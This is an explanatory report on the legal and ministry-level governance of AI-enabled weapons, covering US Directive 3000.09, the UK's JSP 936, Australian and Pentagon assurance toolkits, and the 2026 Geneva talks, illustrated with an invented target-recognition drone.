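| Precaution | The drone breaks off within a set time of an order to stop | The time from order to abort, with jammed radios and tired operators | Whether to wait, give a warning or use another weapon |

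A good test result can mislead about distinction, because the share of attacks that fall on civilian vehicles depends on the mix of vehicles in the area as well as on the software's error rates. Suppose the drone recognises 95% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them. Over a front line with 200 armoured vehicles and 20 civilian ones, it would pick out 190 armoured vehicles and, on average, 0.2 civilian ones. Over a town with 20 armoured vehicles and 980 civilian ones, the same software would pick out 19 armoured vehicles and about ten civilian ones, so about a third of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

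Testers can measure the two percentages, but only somebody who knows the area can estimate the traffic. The army could combine the percentages and the traffic estimate in one requirement. For civilian vehicles to be less than 1% of those attacked, armoured vehicles would have to make up just over half of all vehicles in the area.

"Armoured vehicle" is also only a proxy for "military objective", just as a spoken yes was a proxy for autonomy in the home robot ALMI. A tank may be a burnt-out wreck with children playing on it, or its crew may be climbing out with their hands up. Testers can stage only some of the forms a surrender might take.

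Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and engineers can supply only the first. They can measure the blast and estimate how many people it would reach, though the drone can't detect people inside buildings. The law doesn't specify how many civilian lives a given military advantage can justify. That advantage also changes with circumstances: destroying a tank may bring a large advantage when it is about to cross a bridge, but very little an hour later when the bridge is down. Arkin's ethical governor looked up the answer in a table of invented values. A more cautious army could set the permitted number of people nearby at zero, so that the drone never attacks when it detects anyone near the target, and leave those attacks to a commander.

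Precaution depends a lot on timing. Suppose the drone dives at 50 metres per second, an operator takes six seconds to notice a bus and order an abort, and the signal and controls take another two. Once the drone is within 400 metres of its target, the operator can no longer react in time to stop it. A bus travelling at 15 metres per second covers 120 metres in those eight seconds. Before the drone reaches that point, somebody has to know that the road is clear for at least 120 metres each way, plus the reach of the warhead.

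Limits on time and place help with all three rules, because a commander can form a sensible judgement about one valley for 20 minutes but not about a province for a week. The UK Ministry of Defence requires measures that restrict a system's behaviour and suggests limits on area, time or function. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get more instructions. Testers can check that the drone obeys such a limit, but not that the commander chose a sensible one.

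### When the lawyers have to look again

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

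A rifle passes a weapons review even though somebody could shoot a prisoner with it, because the review does not approve each future use. The lawyers can rely on the soldier to choose the target and on military discipline to apply the law afterwards. The invented drone's software helps choose the target, so the lawyers need the engineers' figures on tractors and buses before they can give an opinion. They also need to know where the army will use the drone, because the same figures could justify approving it for the front line and refusing it for the town.

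A legal review of a drone that uses machine learning may not apply to the drone the army later flies. If engineers retrain the software on new images, its mistakes may change in ways that nobody predicted. Using the drone in a new setting can have the same effect, even without retraining. The British policy says that when the context of use changes, the ministry must re-examine how people control the system and whether responsibility is still clear.

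The American directive is more specific. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Legal reviews must also cover modifications. The word "substantially" is the weak point, because small changes can add up. If each of ten updates raised the rate of attacks on civilian vehicles by a tenth, no single update would look important, but the rate would go from 1% to 2.6%. Engineers should therefore compare each version with the last one that reviewers approved, rather than with the previous version.

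Speed also conflicts with scrutiny. Before a weapon is fielded, American reviewers have to verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, especially when an enemy keeps changing its camouflage. But strictly speaking, engineers would have to restart their trials after each update, and they might want to update the drone every week. The army could agree in advance on a few kinds of minor update, each with a fixed set of trials, and send all other updates back to the lawyers.

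Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited an Australian Army collection on military AI, want assurance built into every stage from research and procurement through legal review to deployment and use. This approach suits learning systems better than a single certificate does. They also ask who should bear the consequences of an army's greater willingness to experiment and take risks, and observe that in war innocent people too often bear them.

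### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version defines three categories of weapon. The examples in the table come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

| Category | Definition, in brief | Example |
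|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Anduril's Altius drone as forces reportedly used it, with an operator making the final decision |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets itself, but an operator can intervene and stop it | The Altius as Anduril marketed it |
| Autonomous | Once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention | Arguably Israel's Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s |

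The operator-supervised category is a subset of the autonomous one. The Altius appears twice because a drone's category depends on both what it can do and what people let it do.

The boundary can also move during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation seems to count as a "specific target group", but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear whether a person selected the targets, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful one. Engineers could test a rule that the drones must request approval again if the formation breaks up, but someone would first have to write that rule, and the drones might be out of radio contact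 when they need approval.

The directive's central standard requires a weapon's design to let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who studied the valley and then launched the drone for 20 minutes might have exercised enough judgement.

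That flexibility is reasonable for a weapon that shoots down incoming missiles, since nobody could approve each shot in time. But almost any weapon could meet the standard taken alone, so the testing duties matter more. The department requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures, analysis of unexpected behaviour, further tests after changes, and monitoring once the weapon is in service. Its definition of failure includes human error, jamming and decoys, so a team whose drone attacks a bus because of an enemy decoy can't leave the attack out of its results on the grounds that the enemy caused it.

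The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission. Suppose a stricter confidence threshold would reduce the number of civilian vehicles the invented drone attacks in the town from ten to two, but also reduce the number of armoured vehicles it finds from 19 of the 20 to 12. The directive allows either setting if officials judge the level of unintended engagements acceptable. The British ALARP test also weighs costs, but unlike the directive's definition, it deliberately favours safety.

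Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

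Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers that also covers legal reviews (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

A larger omission is software that helps choose targets but doesn't fire. An officer who receives 200 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the officer approves them all, the weapons then used count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, even though software did most of the selecting. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the review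 closer to where the identification errors arise.

### Has the directive changed in 2026?

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so anyone preparing a weapon for review would need to check whether the 2023 text is still in force.

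The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops.

Congress may set some of the requirements itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would put the existing review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but add requirements that testers could check. Operators would need a way to supervise the weapon and stop it, with manual control as a fail-safe, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for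 any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

These requirements are much better than the phrase alone. But the committee would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check performance, and the department had just cut that office's proposed budget by two thirds.

### Judgement, control or prohibition

British policy is based on "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". Human judgement can end when a commander launches a drone, whereas control suggests that people can still influence what happens after launch, although British officials allow for human involvement at different points in a system's life. Neither "judgement" nor "control" has a settled definition, and a government could probably describe the same weapon as meeting both standards.

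The difference matters more if engineers make human control something to be tested. In an exercise, testers could mix 50 wrong targets into 1,000 recommendations and count how many the operators reject. If the operators approve 45 of the 50, their presence adds little protection, even if it counts as human control under the policy. Operators could easily do badly, as the crashes among supervising drivers on the Volvo test track suggest. Assaad and colleagues ask whether people in such systems can remain more than "morally inert actioning devices".

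The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants meaningful human control, but since 2021 it has also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require effective human supervision.

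These proposals would restrict the hypothetical drone, which attacks vehicles, but probably not ban it. They would ban a similar drone that targeted infantry, no matter how accurate it was or how closely an operator watched it. British officials take nearly the opposite approach, judging a system by how it does something rather than by what it does. They accept that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but think it much more likely that a team can find an ethical way to deliver them.

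Engineers can use the specification to check whether a weapon complies with a prohibition on targeting people, before anyone runs a trial. The prohibition also removes the hardest recognition problems, such as telling a fighter from a farmer with a tool, or a wounded soldier from one taking cover. But it disadvantages an outnumbered army that could use weapons that target people against advancing infantry and, without them, might shell the whole area. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons has wider appeal but is harder to apply, because somebody still has to decide how much unpredictability is too much.

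### Too unreliable to use

In 2026, whether a weapon can be too unreliable to use became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the supplier that makes the Claude AI models. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive action against the company.

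A supplier can defend a limit on autonomous weapons without claiming that they are wrong in principle. It can argue that nobody has shown the model to be reliable enough, and that using it to select and attack people is reckless until somebody has. This is ordinary reasoning in safety assurance, where a weapon isn't ready if nobody has run enough trials to show that attacks on civilians would be acceptably rare.

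"Any lawful use" only partly answers this. It excludes the worst cases, because using a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers is already unlawful. But a model can be good enough that its use is arguably lawful and still make more mistakes than its maker will accept. The dispute is then about who decides. The supplier knows more about how the model fails, but the armed forces know more about where they would use it, and the difference between the front line and the town shows how much that matters. A blanket refusal may also exclude uses with few civilians nearby, such as defending a ship against missiles.

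The June memorandum requires that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but also that no company be able to prevent the use of a system that American forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Enforcing the reliability requirement therefore depends on the government's own tests, since a supplier could not block the use of a system it considered unreliable.

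The argument from unreliability would also no longer apply if a later model passed the trials. A supplier that still refused would then need another reason, such as the effect of these weapons on how readily governments fight. Anyone who objects to machines killing people at all should say so from the start, because better test results would not remove that objection.

### The Geneva conference

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties ended their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The legal news site Jurist reports that they instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument.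 The parties put off deciding whether it would be binding.

The main opponents of negotiations were the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing IHL governs these weapons. Most participating governments thought IHL was not designed for automated decisions about targets. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

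*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the majority gave up its preferred wording through the final night. Earlier in the week, most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the text called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by half past three the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone.

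The time allowed for drafting therefore ends in 2028, and nobody has promised a treaty by then. The parties would still have to agree on its legal form, and either Russia or the United States could again refuse. A binding protocol would apply only to countries that ratified it. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

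Engineers will therefore have to take their requirements from existing law and national policy for at least the next two years. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the countries that opposed it in Geneva would probably not join.

### Will precise weapons spare civilians?

The White House expects AI to "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and Arkin made a similar case in 2007. The argument has some merit. A small warhead that lands within a metre of a tank endangers far fewer bystanders than a large bomb that lands within ten. A drone can also wait for a bus to pass, which a frightened soldier under fire may not do. If armies are going to fight, denying them more accurate weapons could expose civilians to more harmful ones.

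Precision in this sense means hitting the chosen point. It may spare people nearby, but it does not protect a civilian whom software has mistaken for an enemy officer. The claim that AI will spare civilians therefore needs evidence about who the victims were as well as where the missiles landed.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, raises a deeper objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). Schwarz accepts that work on responsible design is important, but argues that it largely concerns compliance with IHL and other legal requirements, and that what is lawful is not necessarily ethical. Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those on the receiving end of force count as human beings and not as data points, and thinks it is better to ask whether current choices are "likely to propel us into a more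 violent future".

Total civilian deaths could rise even if every weapon and every strike complied with the rules. In an invented example, an air force carries out 100 strikes a month, and each kills four civilians on average. New drones reduce the average to one. Because each strike now seems cheap and less harmful to civilians, commanders order 500 a month, and civilian deaths rise from 400 to 500. Every drone may have met its requirements, and lawyers may have found every strike proportionate, because the rule of proportionality applies to one attack at a time.

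A supporter of precise weapons could argue that the extra strikes might end the war sooner, or stop attacks that would have killed more people. Trials of the drone can't support that claim, because it is about a whole campaign. Schwarz's question is also hard to apply in practice. An engineer who has to decide this month whether the drone may attack near a road can't test whether it will lead to a more violent future, and the people in the bus are better off if somebody sets the limit carefully.

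Ministers can ask both questions before they buy the drones. The armed forces could state the expected harm per strike, how many strikes they expect to carry out, and in what kinds of conflict. If commanders then ordered five times as many strikes, the original justification would no longer hold, even if every drone had worked perfectly.

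## How defence ministries grade and approve ethical risk

Ministers can't examine every military AI project themselves, so the UK Ministry of Defence uses a risk rating to decide which ones they see. It set out the procedure in November 2024 in JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. The directive covers systems ranging from personnel software to target recognition and autonomous vehicles, but not predictive text or low-risk office tools.

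The directive uses "must" for what a team is required to do and "should" for good practice. A more lenient cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", and tells organisations that can't yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

### Five principles and five ratings

A project team starts from the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, each of which brings compulsory work:

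| Principle | What the team must do |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone the system affects, and assess its good and bad effects on each group |
| Responsibility | State who is accountable in each context of use, and where people exercise control |
| Understanding | Work out how much each group needs to know to deal with the system responsibly |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Check the data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias, and plan how to monitor and reduce harm |
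| Reliability | Define the conditions of use, set performance targets and show that the system meets them |

The team has to assess the effects on everyone, including the people a weapon targets, for every mode in which the system can operate. It should also consider eight human security factors (the directive gives the number as seven but lists eight), including physical harm, health, food, cultural heritage and access to information. Because food is on the list, an attack on a column of grain lorries might count as harming people who were nowhere near it.

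The team then assesses the ethical risk, both at the outset and after any material change that may alter it. It considers impact and likelihood together and chooses one of five ratings, which determines who has to approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
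| Major | A body covering the whole ministry, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision further down |

If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, ethical or otherwise, the organisation must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Work must also stop if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent. Each organisation appoints a responsible AI senior officer to ensure that the right processes exist. Every year, the organisation's executive board sends the second permanent under-secretary a statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check.

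A system still needs a safety case as well as an ethical assessment. Engineers apply Defence Standard 00-056 to the safety of the whole system and 00-055 to the safety of its software, and they must report any new hazard from the AI to the people managing safety for the whole system. This is harder than usual partly because machine learning is the only kind of AI that 00-055 covers, so a team using another kind may have to work out additional requirements. Engineers also can't trace a requirement to particular lines of code in a learned component, so the directive requires them to show instead that the training method and the data together achieve what the requirement intended. The safety case and the ethical assessment can share evidence, such as the results of recognition tests.

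### A drone whose rating falls

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and recommends targets to an operator, who decides whether it attacks. The drone makes 1,000 recommendations a year, and 40 of them are civilian vehicles. If nothing stopped those attacks, many people would die, so the team rates the uncontrolled risk as critical. It then proposes three controls:

| Control | What the team assumes | Civilian vehicles attacked per year |
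|---|---|---|
| None | | 40 |
| The drone stays away from towns and main roads | This prevents three quarters of the mistakes | 10 |
| A second program checks each target with a thermal camera | It catches 80% of the remaining mistakes | 2 |
| The operator reviews each target | The operator catches 95% of what is left | 0.1 |

An attack on a bus would be as terrible as before, but the team now expects one wrongful attack every ten years and rates the risk as moderate. This moves the decision from one of the ministry's most senior officials to the Army, which wants the drone. The thresholds in this example are invented, because the published directive leaves the detailed framework to separate guidance.

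For AI components with a risk rating of major or above, a team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get those reasons agreed. A team with a moderate rating can skip this step.

The rating falls so far because JSP 936 bases the approval level on residual risk, the risk that remains assuming the controls are "in place and working as intended". But the team makes its first assessment before any of the controls exist. The rating is therefore partly a forecast by people who want the project approved.

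Trials might later show that the area limit works but the other two controls do not. The thermal program was trained on pictures of many of the same vehicles as the first program, so it catches only 40% of the mistakes that reach it, leaving six a year. The operators, who have seen the software be right hundreds of times, reject only 30% of those six. The drone would then attack about four civilian vehicles a year, 42 times as many as the Army approved.

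Residual risk is still a reasonable basis for choosing the approver, because almost any weapon would look critical if graded without its controls, and officials who had to approve every one would have little time for each. Using residual risk also gives teams a reason to add controls. A ministry could keep these advantages by choosing the approver according to the uncontrolled risk, then letting that person delegate the simple cases.

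An easier safeguard is to recalculate the rating with each control removed in turn. The rate in the example is 0.4 wrongful attacks a year without the area limit, 0.5 without the thermal check, and two without the operator. The moderate rating therefore depends mostly on the operator paying attention, and an approver ought to know that before signing.

### What the special referral adds

The directive singles out AI in weapons, which it calls "kinetic effects", and AI in novel or contentious uses. Such projects may have to go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's policy team for AI, with notice to the Defence AI Centre. If the drone project were referred, someone outside the Army would read its assessment.

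The directive doesn't make clear whether an armed drone rated moderate has to go to the unit. It requires teams to refer these special uses "and any AI-enabled projects" where the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the ministry. If that condition applies only to the other projects, every armed drone goes to the unit. If it also applies to the special uses, the moderate-rated drone doesn't, and the special category would add very little, since high-rated projects go to the top anyway. The first reading makes more sense, but a team in a hurry could defend the second.

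The unit sets policy on AI ethics and receives referrals, but the directive doesn't explicitly give it the power to refuse a project. It could still ask for the risk rating before controls were applied and the evidence for each reduction, which would probably expose a weak assessment quickly.

### Evidence for the controls

A reviewer should start with the operator, because the rating depends more on the operator than on any other control. The exercise described earlier, in which testers slip wrong targets in among real recommendations, would directly measure how often operators miss mistakes. If operators caught all of about 60 wrong targets, testers could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20. The operators should be as tired and hurried during the test as they would be in war.

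The reviewer should also ask what the operator can see. When AI advises an operator, the directive recommends identifying other sources of information to show how much influence the AI has. An operator who sees only the drone's picture has little chance of correcting it.

Human review may have failed to prevent an American strike that hit a school during the war with Iran. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, cite reports that the strike relied on out-of-date data, that an algorithm identified the target, and that human oversight missed the error. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that some personnel at US Central Command "relied too much" on the AI in Maven, their targeting software. Palantir, which makes Maven, later added a function that rechecks the intelligence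 for reasons to reject a target. This should help if the function has newer information, but it may repeat the mistake if it uses the same outdated record.

The relevant tests of the thermal program use vehicles that the first program got wrong. A program could catch 80% of mistakes in a random sample and still miss most of the mistakes that reach it. Testers need to check the area limit by jamming the satellite navigation and seeing what the drone does when it can't determine its position. They should also ask how often commanders can lift the limit, since a control that people switch off on busy days isn't working as intended.

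The combined figure is the hardest to support. At 1,000 recommendations a year, one wrongful attack in ten years is a rate of one in 10,000. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 recommendations without a wrongful attack, and no army is likely to stage that many realistic trials. The figure therefore comes from multiplying three estimates, which is valid only if the controls fail independently. Smoke or dust could defeat both cameras and the operator at once. A few hundred trials of the whole chain in bad conditions could show whether the failures tend to coincide, though they wouldn't prove the figure.

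JSP 936 supports many of these demands. Teams must keep separate data for verification, test at the edges of the operating conditions, and show that the system behaves safely beyond them. They must also analyse any differences between the test system and the final one. After retraining, they must test the old behaviour as well as the new. If a system is too hard to assure, the ministry must not adopt AI for that purpose.

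A team may also argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces, a test similar to the French railway rule for new systems. To make this argument for the drone, someone would have to find out how often soldiers with binoculars mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle.

The directive recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent means of ethics assurance for projects with significant ethical risk. A team could perhaps argue that its assumed controls made the risk no longer significant, and so avoid an independent check on those controls.

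### How implementation has gone

By October 2025, 17 UK defence organisations had appointed responsible AI senior officers, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers' work, describes implementation as at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training in AI ethics. The biggest difficulty in all the officers' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, and some officers relied on technical experts who also had other jobs. The shortage matters in cases like the drone, where someone has to know enough to question whether an operator will catch 95% of mistakes.

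The report concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it bases this on what the organisations said about themselves. It doesn't give the number of projects at each rating, the number that went to the policy unit or the number the ministry stopped. It also mentions recommendations without listing any. A yearly table of ratings before and after controls could show, without identifying any weapon, whether ratings routinely fall from critical to moderate.

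Detailed guidance has been slow to arrive. Part 2 of JSP 936 was supposed to contain the framework for assessing ethical risk and identifying contentious uses. The cover note to Part 1, dated November 2024, said Part 2 would be developed "over the course of 2024", and teams had provisional guidance in the meantime. Almost a year later, the senior officers' report described a risk assessment toolkit, an assurance framework and a set of AI ethics playing cards, but didn't mention Part 2. It said the policy was still being turned into usable guidance for particular systems.

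The ministry also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society and include critics. By October 2025 it had met ten times. The panel helped develop the five principles and has reviewed draft policy and real cases. But the approval table does not include it, so a weapon could be approved without the panel seeing it.

The Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to help British forces choose and attack targets faster, is a difficult test of the procedure. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of interconnected systems, with the first elements due in 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) includes the design rule "Assume automation; prove trust" and calls for explainable decisions and audit trails that nobody can alter, which would be very useful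 to a reviewer.

But JSP 936 requires a rating for each use of AI, and the web could contain many. If ten components each caused one wrongful attack every ten years, each might get a moderate rating like the drone's, while the web as a whole attacked one civilian target a year. The directive does require teams to consider how failures spread between connected systems. Teams would do this better by giving one rating to the whole path from sensor to weapon than by adding a paragraph to each component's assessment.

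Critics have focused on testing, speed and records. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry uses AI. The directive already requires a lot of testing, so the lack of openness seems the bigger problem. Cole and Wilkinson also describe an agreement of August 2026 that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. If the drone's developers used this data, they would have to document where it came from and whether it met legal and ethical requirements. They would also have to find out whether software trained on data from the Ukrainian front worked anywhere else.

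A report on British targeting, covered by the UK Defence Journal, warns that goals such as a set number of targets in a set time risk "excising" human judgement. An operator with a quota is probably less likely to reject 95% of the wrong targets. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, November 2026) raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties, and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. The last criticism is the most serious for JSP 936, because the ministry can't withdraw a drone for attacking buses if nobody records that the vehicles were buses.

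### Australia's checklist, matrix and plan

Australia produced a more practical set of tools several years earlier. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), a technical report rather than government policy, came out of a Canberra workshop with more than 100 participants. It organises the subject around five questions: who is responsible for the AI, and how people can control it, trust it, use it lawfully and record what it does.

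The first tool is a checklist for the early stages of a project. The team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, and how the AI will work with its operators and guard against misuse. The team also explains which frameworks it will use, brings in subject experts, and chooses suitable verification and validation methods.

The second tool is a risk matrix with a row for each issue. Filled in for the drone's operators, one row might contain:

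| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Operators review every recommended target |
| Ethical question | Trust: can operators tell when the software is wrong? |
| Risk to the project if nobody deals with this | High |
| Action | Put 60 wrong targets into a realistic exercise |
| Timeline | Before the first live trial |
| Intended outcome | Operators reject all 60 |
| Person responsible | The head of operator training |
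| Status | Not started |

A row in the Australian matrix is more useful for daily management than a British rating because it includes a name and a deadline. It also rates the risk if nobody acts, so a control that exists only on paper doesn't lower the rating. But the matrix measures risk to the project's objectives, so a flaw that endangered villagers but never delayed the project might get a low score. The matrix also doesn't assign an approval level to each score. A ministry could sensibly use the Australian rows to track the controls and the British table to decide who approves the result.

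The third tool is a legal and ethical assurance plan for larger or riskier programmes. In it, the contractor sets out how it will meet the legal and ethical requirements. This lets the government see problems early, including ones that its weapons reviewers will need to consider. A contract can make the plan enforceable, so a company can't ignore it as easily as a set of principles.

Official doctrine does not yet give Australian Army units some of the procedures they need, so an article on The Cove, the army's professional development site, offers five drafts.

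### The American toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. At its centre is an assessment called SHIELD, which, as Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023) explains, has six steps in sequence. A team developing the drone might use them like this:

1. Set foundations: identify the relevant principles and write down concerns, such as "the software may mark tractors as armoured vehicles".
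2. Hone operationalisations: turn each concern into something measurable, such as the share of tractors it marks wrongly in poor light.
3. Improve and innovate: choose ways to reduce the problem, such as adding pictures of tractors to the training data.
4. Evaluate status: measure again and compare the result with the target.
5. Log for traceability: record the decisions, the evidence and who was responsible.
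6. Detect via continuous monitoring: check whether the error rate changes once the drone is in use.

The written concerns are the most useful part. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes them as a starting point for plans to reduce risk and a list that developers and users can revisit as the product changes. If the team wrote down the concern about tractors in the first week, a tester could ask about it two years later.

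A companion guide, CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, helps teams find sources of risk and quantify them. Johnson (2025), then the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, presented a version of the toolkit for rapid deployment that shows only the most essential questions. The additional features Johnson listed include links to other standards, such as IEEE 7000 and MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety. Those links could save a team from writing up the same hazard twice.

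The toolkit and the guide are both voluntary, and the score doesn't determine who has to approve a project. A team could therefore record a serious problem properly and carry on with the project. Compulsory approval for autonomous weapons comes from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, which doesn't cover a drone whose operator selects each target.

### Scoring how difficult a scenario is

British ratings and the American toolkit both depend on test results, but a result means little unless assessors know how hard the tests were. ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to measure that difficulty. Research teams generate many versions of a military scenario, estimate how ethically difficult each one is, and measure how ready an autonomous system is for it. The programme doesn't build weapons.

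A lone tank in a desert would be an easy scenario for the drone, and a village where fighters and farmers drive the same kind of lorry would be a very hard one. Suppose the drone makes an acceptable recommendation in 98% of 900 easy scenarios and 70% of 100 hard ones. Its overall score is 95%, which hides how badly it does in villages. If each scenario were scored for difficulty, a reviewer could approve the drone for use in the desert but not in the village.

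Somebody still has to decide what makes a scenario difficult. A wounded soldier trying to surrender may present no ethical difficulty to a person and still be almost impossible to recognise from a drone's camera images. If researchers scored only ethical difficulty, the drone would appear to have failed an easy case for no reason, so they need a separate score for how hard the situation is to perceive. The person approving the drone must also decide how many failures in the village are too many, which no difficulty score can settle.

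### What remains of American oversight

American policy has moved away from this kind of work without abolishing it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention ethical use, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy discusses responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". But it doesn't explicitly withdraw the preference for human control, and Defense One warns that commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

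The toolkit was still online in August 2026. In February, the CDAO described it as a way to address "potential risks and ethical considerations". By August, the CDAO had removed "ethical considerations" from the description, but still said that the toolkit put the department's AI ethical principles into practice. The office now reports to the Pentagon's technology chief. An official told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that its team had refocused on carrying out the January strategy. A voluntary toolkit probably depends more on its owners' active support than a compulsory one does.

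Independent testing has changed more. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after a series of embarrassing weapons failures. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The office still exists and published its annual report in March 2026 under an acting director.

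*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list in 2025, nearly four for each of the 46 posts Hegseth allowed. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, counted 99 programmes that had dropped off the list, including the Army's new rifle.

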